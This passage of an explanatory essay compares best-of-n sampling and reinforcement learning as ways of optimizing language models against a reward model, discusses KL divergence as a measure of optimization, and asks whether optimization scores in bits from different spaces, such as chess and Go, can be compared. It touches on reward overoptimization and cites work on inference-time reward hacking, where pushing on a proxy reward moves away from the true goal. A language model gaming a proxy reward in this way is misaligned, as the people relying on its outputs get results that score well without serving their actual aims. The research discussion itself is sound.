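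This is strong evidence because the two methods started from the same model and optimized the same reward, which makes the comparison much easier than one between chess and Go. The experiments used only one reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly with default settings, so they don't show how large the gap would be with other algorithms or settings.

The two methods looked more alike when the researchers measured optimization by the imitation's score. Reinforcement learning still had a larger gap between that score and the gold score at first, but it later reached a higher gold score. A reward score is meaningful only for the reward model that produced it, so it can't serve as a unit for other goals.

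Later theory explains part of the difference. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, under strong assumptions about how the text is generated, that best-of-*n* and the optimal solution to reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence are asymptotically equivalent. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether this still holds when each symbol depends on the one before it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a close variant of best-of-*n*, which draws a random number of answers, has a divergence at most 0.007 above the minimum for the same expected reward.

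The smallest possible divergence for a given expected reward is Garrabrant's measure with the distributions swapped. Best-of-*n* and similar methods exceed this minimum only slightly, while an actual training run can also drift in directions that don't affect the reward. Scoring methods by the minimum alone would remove that drift from the comparison, but it would also give the same score to any two methods that reach the same expected reward, even if their answers are very different.

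*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) warns that language models with the same KL divergence may behave in radically different ways. It found large differences in answer length that the estimated divergence didn't reflect. The divergence is also difficult to estimate from a limited sample of text.

Practice has changed less than these results might suggest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) still uses KL divergence to measure the degree of optimization for both methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, and says researchers watch it closely during training because a very large value can reveal a bug. To find bugs this way, they only need to compare runs of similar methods on similar models.

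### What a comparison of ability needs

Scores in bits from different spaces can always be compared as measures of how unlikely each result was by chance, provided that each score has a stated baseline. A 100-bit result is 2⁷⁰ times less likely by chance than a 30-bit one, even if one comes from chess and the other from chemistry. When a searcher knows nothing about how the values are arranged, the scores can also be used to compare search effort.

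Scores from two different spaces can be compared as measures of ability only if something connects the spaces. The connection can be a shared class of problems, as David proposed, or a shared reference searcher, as in the reversal. It can also be a mapping from one space to the other that preserves the ranking, the baseline, and whatever the searcher relies on to guide its search.

A number game shows how demanding that last requirement is. Two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If we write the numbers in a three-by-three magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, this becomes noughts and crosses. A program that searches every possible continuation does the same work on both games, so its results on one also apply to the other. People who can see a line of three at a glance usually find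 the number version harder, so the mapping doesn't preserve the visible lines they rely on.

David's hill and mountain range also have a mapping between them, since both grids contain the same heights. Like any shuffle, it preserves the scores but moves neighbouring points apart, so it can't be used to predict how a climber will do. This is the best argument for his claim that measures of power on different spaces "do not compare meaningfully". Every change to the measure that gives the two summits different scores adds a common class, a common reference or a common way of moving, and so no longer compares scores from separate spaces.

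The best argument for comparing scores from different spaces is that all optimizers act in one world. An observer with beliefs about that whole world can measure chess games, bridges and butterflies against a single baseline. People affected by powerful optimizers may also care more about how far the effects depart from what would otherwise have happened than about how clever the search was. On that view, a score of 100 bits is meaningfully higher than a score of 30, even if the two come from different spaces.

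But putting the hill and the range into one world doesn't make them equally hard to climb. The argument justifies comparing how improbable the results are, while David was talking about the power of optimizers. If power means ability, he was right about the raw scores.

AlphaZero and Deep Blue can be compared directly at chess, because AlphaZero also learned that game and beat Stockfish, a program much stronger than Deep Blue. Nobody has a mapping between Go and chess that preserves the difficulty of play, so comparing AlphaZero's Go with Deep Blue's chess requires a shared reference. One could measure how many times its usual amount of computation a standard search method would need to match each program at its own game. Alpha-beta search, the method Deep Blue used, brought chess programs to the highest level of play but left Go programs at a weak amateur level, so it would need an enormous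 amount of computation to match AlphaZero at Go. A reference better suited to Go, such as a search that plays out random games to judge a position, would shrink AlphaZero's lead and might reverse it.
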